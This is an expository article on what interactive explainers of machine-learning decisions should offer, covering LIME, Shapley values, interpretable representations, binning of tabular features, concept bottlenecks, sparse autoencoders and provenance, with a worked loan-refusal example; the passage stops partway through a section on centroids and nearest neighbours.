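# What an interactive explainer of machine-learning decisions should offer its users: readable features, provenance, a choice of explanation, stability and control

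## Interactive explainers and the origin of the list of desired properties

An interactive explainer is software that shows a person why a machine-learning model made a decision, and lets that person question the explanation and reshape it. A machine-learning model is a program that derives a rule from past cases. For example, a bank supplies the records of earlier borrowers, and the program then sorts new applicants into good and bad risks. Often nobody can read the resulting rule. A neural network may combine millions of numbers to reach a yes or no, and the clerk who tells a customer about a refusal may not know the reason either.

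Three groups of people use explainers for different purposes. Engineers look for mistakes in the models they build. Operators, such as loan officers or doctors, need to decide whether to accept a given output. People whose cases the model decides want to know what counted against them and what they could do about it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a pneumonia-risk model that had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of death, probably because hospitals treat asthma patients early and aggressively. The model's high test accuracy did not reveal the error, which was found because the model had parts that a doctor could inspect one by one.

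Most explainers are static and give one answer per request. Weld and Bansal argue for interactive ones because a complete trace of a neural network's computation would be far too complex to follow, while any simplification leaves something out, and the user cannot know whether the omitted part mattered. They propose letting users ask follow-up questions for more detail until they are satisfied. The argument has a gap, since the follow-up answers may be simplified in the same way as the first, and a user can be satisfied without understanding the model any better.

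In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach (2020), computer scientists at the University of Bristol, point out that most "interactive" tools let a user adjust a plot or choose among several techniques, but not change what the explanation is about. They wanted the explainee to be able to steer the content of the explanation, which they call personalisation. Their list of desired properties came from an attempt to build a system that allows this.

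### One refused loan and the basic vocabulary

A toy model helps to fix the terms. It is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, and it works on four features (the pieces of information that a model takes as input):

1. If income is at least 38 thousand, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has at most 1 open loan, approve.
3. Otherwise, if savings are at least 2,000 and age is above 25, approve.
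4. Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant has an income of 36 thousand, 2 open loans and savings of 500, and is 24 years old. The tree refuses.

Anyone who can see the tree can explain the refusal by following the applicant's path through it: income below 38 thousand, more than one open loan, savings below 2,000. The tree tests savings before age, so this path ends before the age test. An explanation read directly from the model that made the prediction is *ante-hoc*. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method that runs afterwards, either because the model is too complex to read or because its owner lets outsiders see only inputs and outputs. A common post-hoc method uses a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, often only for cases close to the one being explained.

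An ante-hoc explanation is truthful about the model by construction, so if it looks absurd, the model itself has a fault. A surrogate can misdescribe the model. Sokol and Flach note that when a post-hoc explanation looks absurd, the fault may lie in the model or in the explainer, and the explainee cannot tell which. Cynthia Rudin, whose work they cite, concludes from this problem that developers of high-stakes systems should stop explaining opaque models and build readable ones. Weld and Bansal reply, in effect, that readable models perform much worse on images, audio and text, where features run into the millions, and that post-hoc explanation may be the only option there. They are closer to Rudin on loans, because they grant that readable models can compete when there is a moderate number of meaningful features, and a loan application looks like such a case.

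An explanation's content is separate from its origin. A *counterfactual* states how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The refused applicant has three: an income of 38 thousand or more, one fewer open loan, or savings of at least 2,000 together with an age above 25. An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction, and these numbers depend heavily on the method used.

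### How LIME and Shapley values produce an attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing attribution methods share one form. Each replaces the model, for the single case at hand, with a sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present with its actual value and 0 if the feature counts as absent, and φᵢ is that feature's attribution. The methods differ in their choice of φᵢ values and their definition of "absent".

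In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which finds the numbers by experiment. LIME first redescribes the case in units that a person can read, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of these units, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the designer sets, so closer copies count more. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results by least squares, with a cap on the number of units to keep the answer short. Because the copies are chosen at random, a second run can give different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with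 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. With 5,000 copies, an explanation took under 3 seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees but around ten minutes for an image network of the day, a difference that matters to anyone planning a dialogue.

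Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Carried over to models, as *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package of that name, puts it in plain terms, the value is a feature's average contribution to the prediction, where the average takes in every way of knowing some of the other features and not the rest. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values. With n features in all, the attribution of feature i is

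φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the refused loan, the sum can be done by hand. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and absent features take the values of a reference applicant whom the tree approves, with an income of 45 thousand, 1 open loan, savings of 3,000 and an age of 40. The refused applicant's values then replace the reference values one feature at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders. In every order, exactly one replacement turns the approval into a refusal. That replacement is income in 10 orders, open loans in 10, savings in 2 and age in 2. Income and open loans therefore get −10/24 each, about −0.42, while savings and age get −2/24 each, about −0.08. The four numbers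 add up to −1, the change from approval to refusal. Age receives a share even though the applicant's own path through the tree never reached the age test.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of the additive form satisfies three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output; an absent feature must get zero; and if a change to the model makes a feature's contribution increase or stay the same, regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. (They call this last condition consistency, which in discussions of explainers usually means agreement between explanations of similar cases or from different models.) The theorem holds for a *given* way of switching features off, but it does not settle which way to use. For example, suppose the reference applicant has an income of 45 thousand and matches the refused applicant in everything else. Income then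 gets the entire −1 and the other three features get zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this sensitivity to the reference point and adds that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one.

Averaging over many people avoids relying on a single reference, but it requires choosing how to fill in the missing values. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known values. The conditional version fills them in as they tend to occur alongside the known values, so that a low income brings low savings with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the interventional version measures how the prediction would change if somebody forced a feature to a baseline value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once somebody observes the feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes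 that the two give the same result when the features are independent, which income and savings hardly ever are. Otherwise, two programs can report different quantities under the name "Shapley values". Specialists disagree about the better default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum for the view that the interventional version is right for almost all purposes, while *shapr* warns that it misleads when features depend strongly on each other. Lundberg and Lee define their SHAP values by the conditional version but offer approximations that assume independence to make the computation practical.

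### Glass-Box

In *Glass-Box*, Sokol and Flach (2018) presented their own prototype, a voice-operated device that explained a mock lender's decisions without using attributions or surrogates. The lender's decisions came from a decision tree trained on part of the German credit data, a public data set that labels borrowers as good or bad credit risks. Users spoke to the device or typed into a chat window. At first the device asked for the applicant's details one by one, which proved tiresome even with 13 attributes. The designers therefore prepared ten fictional applicants, each on a printed card with a code for the device to scan. After picking a card, users could still correct the details, for example by saying that the applicant was 27 and not 45. They could then ask why the lender had made its decision, put limits on the answer, or ask a what-if question.

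The answers were counterfactuals taken straight from the tree. The program lists every distinct test in the tree and describes each leaf (an endpoint that holds a decision) by the outcomes of the tests on the path to it. It then compares the applicant's leaf with the leaves that hold the opposite decision, counts the differences, and offers the explanation with the fewest changes first. In the loan example, the leaf for a sufficient income differs from the refusal leaf in one test, and so does the leaf for having at most one open loan. Sokol and Flach score a feature as zero when it appears on only one of the two paths. Taken literally, that rule would count the leaf for savings and age as a single change, because the refusal path never tests age, although a 24-year-old needs two. A program therefore also has to check the applicant's actual values before presenting such an answer.

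A decision tree was a sensible choice for a first attempt because it guaranteed that every explanation was true of the model. But Glass-Box is therefore evidence about the easiest case, because it had no surrogate that could be wrong, no random sampling, and features that were already in plain words.

The evidence about how people received the device is thin. Sokol and Flach showed it at an artificial intelligence conference in 2018 and at a public research festival, and collected comments from 6 experts and 11 festival visitors. The conversations were informal and unstructured, and where necessary Sokol and Flach used their own list of desired properties to prompt participants. Most participants enjoyed asking questions aloud. Some found the synthetic voice "slow", "unnatural" and "clunky", and a number of them turned it off and read the answers instead. Many were satisfied with what they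 learned, and said that the personalised explanations gave them the information they wanted, while the default explanation had not. The most common worry was that users could not argue with the device, or convince it that the decision was wrong and missed the complexity of their case.

Seventeen comments of this kind can expose a fault, such as a voice that several people find clunky, but they cannot show that the explanations helped anyone. The designers approached only people who had already shown an interest in the device and were willing to talk afterwards. They did not test what the participants had understood or include a comparison group, and the article gives "most", "many" and "some" instead of counts. Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure, because Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Derek Koehler that presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the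 claim more likely to be true. The 2018 paper had announced a better test, a questionnaire study at the conference that would compare the counterfactuals with showing people the tree, but the 2020 article reports no such comparison. Sokol and Flach describe the feedback as a way to find weak components and plan formal studies. For those studies they recommend "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden human plays the part of the language interface so that a bad voice cannot spoil the test of the explanations.

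In the demonstrations, users tended to apply the explanation of one applicant's case to other, similar applicants, which Glass-Box explanations do not support.

### The Explainability Fact Sheets

The list also draws on a survey of the literature. For *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) collected criteria that other researchers had proposed or tacitly used in papers on explanation in computer science and the social sciences. They merged duplicates and arranged the rest as a form for makers of explainers to fill in. The form has 36 entries under five headings. Nine are functional, such as the types of model a method can handle and how long it takes to run. Ten are operational and concern deployment, including the medium, the audience and the information behind each explanation. Eleven concern usability, including soundness (how truthfully the explanation reflects the model),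 brevity and personalisation. Four concern safety, including how much an explanation leaks about the model or its training data. The last two concern validation, by user studies or by synthetic experiments.

A list compiled this way records what researchers have asked for. It does not show that an explainer with a given property serves its users better. Sokol and Flach say that nobody should treat the list as final, and they warn that many of its entries cannot be achieved together.

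For interactive explainers, they draw on 21 of the 36. They call twelve of these "desiderata", including personalisation, and discuss the other nine as general properties to settle before building anything. Three of the nine concern delivery: the medium, the communication protocol and the audience. The other six concern what the explanation is made of and how it behaves when somebody questions it or asks for it again.

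| Property | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model transparency | Whether the explainee has to understand the features or the model | Income, loans, savings and age need no translation |
| Explanation domain | Whether the explanation uses the model's own terms or a translation of them | "Savings below 2,000" or "low savings" |
| Provenance | Whether the explanation rests on the model, on data or on both | The tree alone for a counterfactual; the tree and a reference applicant for the Shapley values above |
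| Explanation family | Association, contrast or causal mechanism | "Income counted −0.42" is an association; "with one loan fewer, approval" is a contrast |
| Interactiveness | Whether the explainee can steer the explanation and undo a step | Asking for a counterfactual that leaves income alone |
| Explanation invariance | Whether the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed | The same three counterfactuals every time |

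Some of these six are *desiderata*, qualities worth having, while others are *descriptors*, facts worth reporting, where no value is better than another until one knows the purpose. Sokol and Flach blur the difference when they introduce the entries as "properties – or, to put it otherwise, desiderata". The difference matters for portability, one of the functional entries. Four years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had included it in their own, shorter list of demands, requiring an explainer to work with any model. In the Fact Sheets, portability is a neutral question about which models a method can handle, and Sokol and Flach point out that a method that handles all of them has to be post-hoc and cannot use anything particular to the model it is explaining.

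Later, the same paper does distinguish descriptors from desiderata. Functional and operational entries belong to a specific method and its implementation, while usability entries are goals that every method should pursue. By that rule, transparency, domain, provenance and family are descriptors and interactiveness is a desideratum, but invariance, a safety entry, is left unclassified. The rule is a good start but too simple. No particular provenance is best, but explainees are clearly better off knowing the provenance, so disclosing it is a desideratum. Unreadable features may be just a fact about the method to an engineer, but they make the explanation worthless to a refused applicant. Invariance is desirable only alongside other properties. A program that gave every refused applicant the answer "your income" would be perfectly stable, and would even name a test failed by anyone whom the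 tree refused, but it would never mention that paying off one loan would have been enough.

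## Interpretable representations for features people cannot read

A house buyer can follow and dispute an explanation such as "The ceiling height of 3.2 metres raised the estimated price." Some models instead receive an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers into which a neural network has condensed a sentence or a photograph. The explanation "The 214th number, at 0.83, raised the score" may be just as true, but even the engineer who trained the network is unlikely to know what that number measures.

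"Transparent" can describe the features, the model, or the units of the explanation, and any one of these can be transparent without the others. A weighted sum of embedding values is a short, readable model with unreadable features, while a neural network that uses income and savings is an opaque model with readable ones. When LIME explains a network's classification of a photograph, the pixels and the network are both unreadable, but the explanation uses patches of the picture that a person can interpret. In the Fact Sheets, Sokol and Flach show that transforming a readable feature can easily make it unreadable. For example, everybody understands a room's temperature, but not the squared sum of its temperature and height. They suggest listing the transformations that produced the feature, or explaining by similar cases, which avoids naming features. LIME and similar methods instead translate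 the input into a form that people can read.

### Inputs as rows of switches

The translation usually turns an input into a row of on-off switches, one for each unit that a person can recognise. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, write it as a pair of functions:

IR: X → {0, 1}ᵈ and IR⁻¹: {0, 1}ᵈ → X

X is the set of possible inputs and d is the number of units. IR turns the case under explanation into a row of ones, since all its units are present. IR⁻¹ builds an input from any row of ones and zeros. The explainer needs this inverse because the model accepts only inputs from X. To find out what happens when unit 3 is absent, the explainer has to build a text, picture or applicant without unit 3 and run the model on it.

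For text, the units are tokens, which can be words, word stems or short phrases. "The service was not good" has five words, each of which the explainer can keep or delete, giving 2⁵ = 32 variants. Text classifiers generally accept shorter texts, so deleted words need no placeholder, although some variants, such as "The was good", are unlike anything people write. A designer can preserve the link between "not" and "good" by making "not good" a single unit instead of treating each word separately.

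A photograph has no divisions like the spaces between words, so a segmentation algorithm first splits it into regions, often along edges between colours. These regions may not match parts a person would name, such as an ear or a tail. An image network requires a value for every pixel, so the explainer covers a region with a plain colour instead of deleting it.

In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) judge tables the most complicated type of data to translate into readable features. They find it unnatural to count a numerical feature as present only when another case has exactly the same value. If the explained food has 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, for example, products with 0 grams and with 100 grams would both count as lacking the feature. The usual solution is to cut the range into bins, such as below 40, 40 to 80, and 80 or more. The feature is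 then coded 1 when a value falls in the same bin as the explained case and 0 otherwise. To turn a 0 back into a number, the explainer picks one of the other bins at random and draws a value from it. Bins are more natural units, but they only partly fix the problem, because products with 0 and with 100 grams are still both coded 0 when the explained food has 70.

### Where the one-to-one correspondence breaks

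Once the regions of a photograph and the covering colour are fixed, each row of switches yields exactly one picture. Eleven regions give 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows and as many pictures. Deleting words from a sentence works in much the same way. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) argues that this one-to-one correspondence helps to make explanations unique. Because the model also has exactly one output for each row, a sufficiently flexible surrogate can match it on all 2,048 pictures. LIMEtree, which uses regression trees as surrogates, guarantees perfect agreement under certain conditions, one of which is a representation of this kind.

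Tables lose the correspondence twice. Binning gives the same label to every value in a bin, and the on-off coding then merges all the bins except the applicant's own. If each of the four loan features has four bins, the bins divide the possible applicants into 4⁴ = 256 boxes, but there are only 2⁴ = 16 rows of switches. The row of four ones stands for a single box. The row of four zeros stands for 3⁴ = 81 boxes, which may hold approvals and refusals alike. Such a row has no single output of the model attached to it, only an average that depends on which values the explainer happens to draw. (Drawing values also makes repeated runs differ.)

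Sokol and Flach suggest a partial fix. The explainer can draw whole applicants in the original units, translate them into switches afterwards, and record which row came from which applicant. This removes the random step back from switches to numbers. The merged boxes stay merged, however, and the explainer must now take care to draw applicants close to the one whose decision it is explaining.

### A dog behind coloured patches

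For images, the one-to-one correspondence between rows and pictures holds in theory but can fail in practice. If a region already has a uniform colour and the explainer covers it with the region's average colour, switching the region off changes nothing, so two different rows yield the same picture. LIME uses average colours by default.

Sokol and Flach covered all but one region of a photograph that Inception v3, a widely used image network, had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The probability fell only to 77% when they filled each covered region with its own average colour, but to 9% when they filled the same regions with black. The average colours blurred the dog without removing it, and the edges between patches still traced its outline. The 2024 version of the study has slightly different figures (84%, 78% and 15%) and adds a third method, a separate random colour for each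 region, which left the probability at 56%.

An attribution that uses average colours therefore compares the photograph with pictures that the network still labels almost the same way. In LIMEtree's example of how this affects the numbers, LIME had given the one uncovered region a score of 0.4 and an adjacent region 0.3. If the regions' influences were separate and added up, also uncovering the second region should have added about 30 percentage points, but it added 4.

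Covering regions in black is better at changing the prediction, but it is less clear that it removes information cleanly. With all but one region black, the network's top labels were "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%, so the remaining region was still enough for it to recognise a dog, and mostly a dog very like the right one. The fall to 9% reflects a switch between similar breeds as much as a failure to recognise the dog. A large black shape may also itself push the network towards a label, in which case the covering adds evidence as well as hiding some.

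The larger experiments have the same ambiguity. For the 2020 version, Sokol and Flach took 100 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and divided each into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. They covered random sets of regions, in steps from none to all, with black, white, red, green, blue, pink, average colours or random colours, and measured the squared change in the probability of the original label. For the later version, they raised the number of random sets at each step from 20 to 100 and tried more ways of choosing random colours. Average colours changed the prediction least in every setting. The gap widened as the regions became smaller, since a small region tends to be nearly one colour. The other colours all had similar effects.

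Sokol and Flach conclude that designers should avoid average colours. The evidence supports this, at least for this network and these photographs, but it does not show that black or pink is a good choice, because the measure favours any covering that disturbs the prediction, whatever the reason. Two colours with similar average scores can still perform differently on a particular photograph. White did as well as black overall, but Sokol and Flach warn that it may fail on the photograph of the dog, which stands in front of snow.

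Snow also appears in a famous demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME explanations to expose a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Sokol and Flach doubt those explanations because covering a patch of snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. But failing to hide the snow should make it look less important than it is. Their objection is therefore a stronger reason to distrust an explanation that leaves out the background than one that names it.

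### The income threshold inside a bin

The refused loan applicant earns 36 thousand, and the tree's income threshold is 38 thousand. If incomes from 30 to 45 thousand form one bin, the binary representation does not include that threshold. A second applicant who earns 40 thousand and has the same other details therefore has the same representation. The tree approves the second applicant and refuses the first, but an explainer that works from this representation has to give both the same explanation.

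If the explainer keeps the other three features fixed and draws incomes evenly from the bin, the tree approves applicants with incomes between 38 and 45, which is 7 out of every 15, or 47%. The row of four ones is supposed to represent a refused applicant, but it now covers these approved applicants too.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied LIME's default form for tables, which cuts every feature into four bins. They proved that, with a large enough sample, the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls in. It therefore stays the same while an applicant's income varies within a bin and can change completely when the income crosses a boundary, whether or not the model has a threshold there. LIME works well for linear models, where its numbers are proportional to the model's weights and a feature that the model does not use gets zero, apart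 from sampling noise. For models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees like the lender's do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

Even the sign of an attribution can depend on the sample. Suppose the other income bins are below 30, 45 to 60, and above 60 thousand, and the other three features stay fixed. A linear surrogate with a constant term and a single switch for "income between 30 and 45" gives that switch an attribution equal to the approval rate inside the bin minus the approval rate outside it. The rate inside is 7/15, or 0.47. Outside, the tree refuses everyone below 30 and approves everyone above 45. If the explainer draws equally from the three outside bins, the outside rate is 2/3 and the attribution is −0.20, so the applicant's income bracket counts against approval. If it draws two thirds of the outside cases from the lowest bin, the outside rate is 1/3 and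 the attribution is +0.13, so the same bracket counts in favour, even though the applicant and the model are unchanged.

Sokol and Flach worked out the general result for ordinary least squares, the plainest way of fitting a linear surrogate. Take two features and no constant term. Let w₁₁ be the number of sampled cases that share both of the applicant's bins, w₁₀ the number that share only the first and w₀₁ the number that share only the second. Let ȳ₁ be the model's average output over all cases that share the first bin, and ȳ₂ the average over all that share the second. The two attributions θ₁ and θ₂ then satisfy

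θ₁ + [w₁₁ / (w₁₁ + w₁₀)] θ₂ = ȳ₁

[w₁₁ / (w₁₁ + w₀₁)] θ₁ + θ₂ = ȳ₂

Only counts and averages enter these equations. A threshold at 38 affects the result through the average, but nobody can recover the threshold from that average. Two different sets of bins yield the same explanation whenever their ratios and averages agree. In one of the paper's examples, the counts w₁₁, w₁₀ and w₀₁ are 4, 4 and 8 under the first set and 5, 5 and 10 under the second, so the ratios are 1/2 and 1/3 both times. Somebody can therefore get a particular explanation by adding cases to the right bins, without changing the model. LIME gives nearby cases more weight, but this does not preserve the threshold, because the default version for tables measures nearness between rows of switches. Incomes of 31 and 44 thousand count as equally near to the applicant's 36 thousand.

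Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three bins per feature do not necessarily help, since the coding merges everything outside the applicant's own bin. The boundaries of that bin matter most, and they propose letting a decision tree choose them so that the model's predictions agree within each bin. For approvals and refusals, they measure disagreement by Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible decisions, where p is the share of cases that receive each decision. The bin from 30 to 45 thousand has an impurity of 2 × 7/15 × 8/15, or 0.498, almost the maximum of 0.5. Splitting it at 38 thousand gives two bins with zero impurity.

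Sokol and Flach compared divisions made by trees with LIME's quartile bins (four bins with equally many cases in each) on four public data sets, two for predicting categories and two for predicting numbers. The trees reached a similar uniformity with far fewer boxes. On the Boston house-price data, a tree needed 80 boxes to overtake the quartile bins, which had 441. On the diabetes data, it needed 224 against 428. The comparison favours the trees because tree fitting minimises the quantity used as the score, and Sokol and Flach scored the trees on the same data they had fitted them to. They also used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so it is unknown how large the advantage would be for an actual opaque model and new cases. It would be surprising, though, if bins chosen without using the predictions did better.

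Bins that follow the model can be awkward to read. An applicant understands "low income" at once, but a tree might return "income between 37.6 and 41.2 thousand", or a box defined by two features. The awkward version is often more useful to a refused applicant because it includes the number to aim for.

### Which question the units answer

Readable units are necessary, but Sokol and Flach themselves say the representation defines the question the explanation answers. The designer, or a segmentation algorithm with default settings, has usually chosen that question before the user sees the explanation.

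A network might label a photograph "dog" if it detects either the ears or the muzzle. If the ears and muzzle are separate regions, covering either one alone does not change the label, so a method that covers one region at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of covered and uncovered regions gives each a score of 0.5. If a single region contains the whole face, covering it removes the label, and the face gets the full score of 1. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, and a user who sees only the zero scores will conclude that the face did not matter.

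This is a good argument for letting explainees redraw the units. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach propose letting explainees merge and split image regions before the explainer measures anything, so that a region matches an ear or a tail. If two of eleven regions are merged, they are switched on and off together, which halves the number of possible pictures from 2,048 to 1,024. The explainer then measures their joint influence instead of adding separate scores, which gave very misleading results for the adjacent regions of the Eskimo dog. Explainees could also group words into phrases for text and choose the bins for tables, although Sokol and Flach think that user input is often unnecessary for both. Their own results on binning suggest otherwise for tables. A loan applicant who asks for a bin that ends at 38 thousand gets a far better explanation than one who accepts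 the default, but an applicant is unlikely to ask for that boundary without already knowing the threshold. An explainer could avoid this problem by proposing boundaries based on the model's predictions and letting the applicant adjust them.

The benefit of redrawing is still a conjecture. In 2024 Sokol and Flach still listed user-guided representations and targeted user studies as future work, and they thought the approach would be hard to scale without a specific application. A redrawn region can also be easy to read but name a concept that the model does not use. People redraw a picture according to how they would recognise a dog, and the explainer scores whatever regions they make. A high score for a region called "ear" shows that the pixels there mattered, but the network may have responded to the texture of the fur or the edge of a collar, and have nothing in it that corresponds to an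 ear.

The risk of this mistake depends on the kind of input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, think that image patches are fairly safe, since the plausible readings of a dog's ear (its shape, its colour, its texture) are few and closely related. They consider words given to a language model much riskier. In the argument "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", a high score for the word "Socrates" could reflect the word itself, a personal name, the subject of a premise, a place in a pattern of reasoning, or just a capital letter at the start of a sentence. The explainee can read the word but cannot tell which of these the model responded to.

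### Concepts inside the model

One response is to build the model to compute with readable concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* does this in two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in a photograph. The second computes the decision from those predictions alone. An explanation in terms of the concepts therefore refers to values the model actually used, and a user can correct a mistaken concept prediction and see whether the decision changes.

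The difficulty is *leakage*, where the concept predictions carry information that their names do not suggest. They are normally scores between 0 and 1, so they can encode more than a yes or no. In the loan example, suppose the first stage's score for "low income" falls evenly from 1 at 30 thousand to 0 at 45 thousand. An income of 38 thousand then scores 7/15, or about 0.47, and a second stage that approves anyone with a score of 0.47 or less has reconstructed the tree's exact threshold. The refused applicant, who earns 36 thousand, sees "low income: 0.60" and will probably read it as a degree of confidence, but the second stage uses it as a measure of income. An officer who "corrects" the score to 1, because the income is indeed low, makes the second stage treat the applicant as someone earning 30 thousand or less. If the designer trains both stages together, the scores can also come to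 encode unrelated facts, such as the applicant's age.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes most of this channel but brings back the problem of the bins. With a cutoff of 0.5, an applicant with an income of 37.8 thousand no longer counts as low-income, and a second stage that approves the applicant on that basis makes a different decision from the original tree.

Concept bottlenecks also need people to name and label the concepts in advance, which is hardly possible for a language model that handles text on any subject. Here researchers have tried to find units in the trained model itself. The individual neurons are poor candidates because of *superposition*: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of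 a few items from a long list. If φ(x) is the layer's activity at some point in a text, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b) + c)ᵢ

φ(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where W, b, c and the directions dᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one concept. As the second line is only approximate, some of the layer's activity falls outside the explanation altogether, whereas a row of ones always gives back the original photograph.

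Zhang and Wang ask what such features would have to be like to serve as units of explanation. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one, with no concept missing and no feature that never fires. Only a few features would be active on any one input, because nobody can read a list of a thousand terms. Choosing the total number of features raises the same problem as choosing the size of image regions. If there are too few, they have to combine several concepts or leave some out, and if there are too many, some duplicate each other or never fire.

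Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 existing autoencoders, examining over 28,000 of their features. A language model first described each feature from examples that activate it strongly. A judge, also a language model, then received only the description and three new examples, and had to rank the examples by how strongly the feature responds to them. This is stricter than asking whether the feature fires at all. If a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both rare, the description "mentions of Socrates" is incomplete but will still pass a yes-or-no test on random text, because neither turns up there and "does not fire" is always right.

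The judge got the whole order right for roughly 60% to 65% of the questions. Guessing would succeed one time in six, so the descriptions do carry information, and this is the best evidence in the study that such features can be made readable. The study's main finding is that descriptions work less well for the features that account for the largest share of the activity, which tend to dominate any explanation. The judge scored 61.8% on the top quarter of features by activity and 64.1% on the rest. Zhang and Wang call dominant features "systematically less interpretable", but the difference, though statistically significant overall, is 2.3 percentage points. Two of the seven autoencoder designs showed no significant difference, while the worst showed a gap of nearly 6 points. For anyone relying on the explanations, the bigger concern is that the judge failed on more than a third of the questions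 for features of every rank.

Duplication looks more serious. In the typical autoencoder, features in the dominant quarter appeared in pairs with nearly the same direction dᵢ about 1.6 times as often as an average feature would. Zhang and Wang describe a case from a small language model in which one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two fired 316 and 57 times in all, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activity raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). An explanation would name one feature or the other depending on the context, so users would see two different reasons for nearly the same effect on the model's output.

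Adding a direction and watching the output can also show whether a model uses a concept. Zhang and Wang stress that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, because a feature can be active, readable and unique even if the later layers don't use it.

Explainers have begun to offer these features to users. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool for models that sort texts into categories. In a classifier of news articles, for example, one feature responds to sports statistics. The user can read passages that activate the feature, type a sentence to test whether it also activates the feature, and see which mistakes the classifier makes on such passages. Typing a sentence can directly show that a feature's description is too narrow, like the one that mentions Socrates but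 omits Los Angeles. The tool also plots the feature's activity against the predicted probability of each category. The two can match closely even if the classifier ignores the feature and relies on something that occurs alongside it, so a user who wants to know whether the feature matters still has to change it and run the classifier again. Kerrigan and colleagues evaluated the tool in a pilot with five PhD students, who are much more like the engineers who build classifiers than like the people whose texts are classified.

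## Provenance: what an explanation was computed from

A program could base the claim that a feature matters to a news classifier on a plot like SAEfarer's or on a rerun of the classifier with the feature changed. If it reports both results in the same readable words, the reader can't tell whether anyone tested the classifier or only looked through a collection of articles.

Sokol and Flach call this missing information "provenance". According to the Fact Sheets, an explanation can be based on the predictive model, a data set, or ideally both. An explainer can query the model or read its internal parameters, and it can inspect or compare cases from the training, validation or evaluation sets. Where possible, every explanation should come with an "explainability trace", which lists the training cases that influenced the prediction and describes the role of the model and its parameters. Even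 a simple device such as Glass-Box needs a trace. It derives its counterfactuals from the model's rules, but it could also offer what Sokol and Flach call an exemplar, which is the record of a similar person in the training data, taken from a leaf of the tree.

Provenance is different from soundness, which measures how truthfully an explanation reflects the model. A bank could run LIME on the loan tree, record every bin, sample and random seed, and still give the applicant an explanation that does not show the threshold at 38 thousand, though the record would help someone find out what went wrong. A clerk could also pass on a true counterfactual without knowing where it came from.

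Some researchers use "provenance" more broadly. In *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) want explanations to include the domain knowledge that a system relied on and how people obtained it. For a medical system that applies published guidelines, this may be the most important thing to know. But a bank could document the lineage of every past loan in its training data without telling a refused applicant whether "income: −0.42" compares them with one approved customer or with thousands. A link under an answer gives the reader a place to check it, but may not show what the answer was computed from, because the system may have found the link after writing the answer.

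### Centroids and nearest neighbours

Sokol and Flach use two simple methods to illustrate purely model-driven and purely data-driven explanations, though neither example is as pure as they suggest. K-means sorts cases into k groups and represents each group by its centroid, the average of its members. They call an explanation by centroids purely model-driven. A k-nearest-neighbours model decides a new case by looking up the k most similar stored cases, and they call an explanation that uses only those cases purely data-driven.

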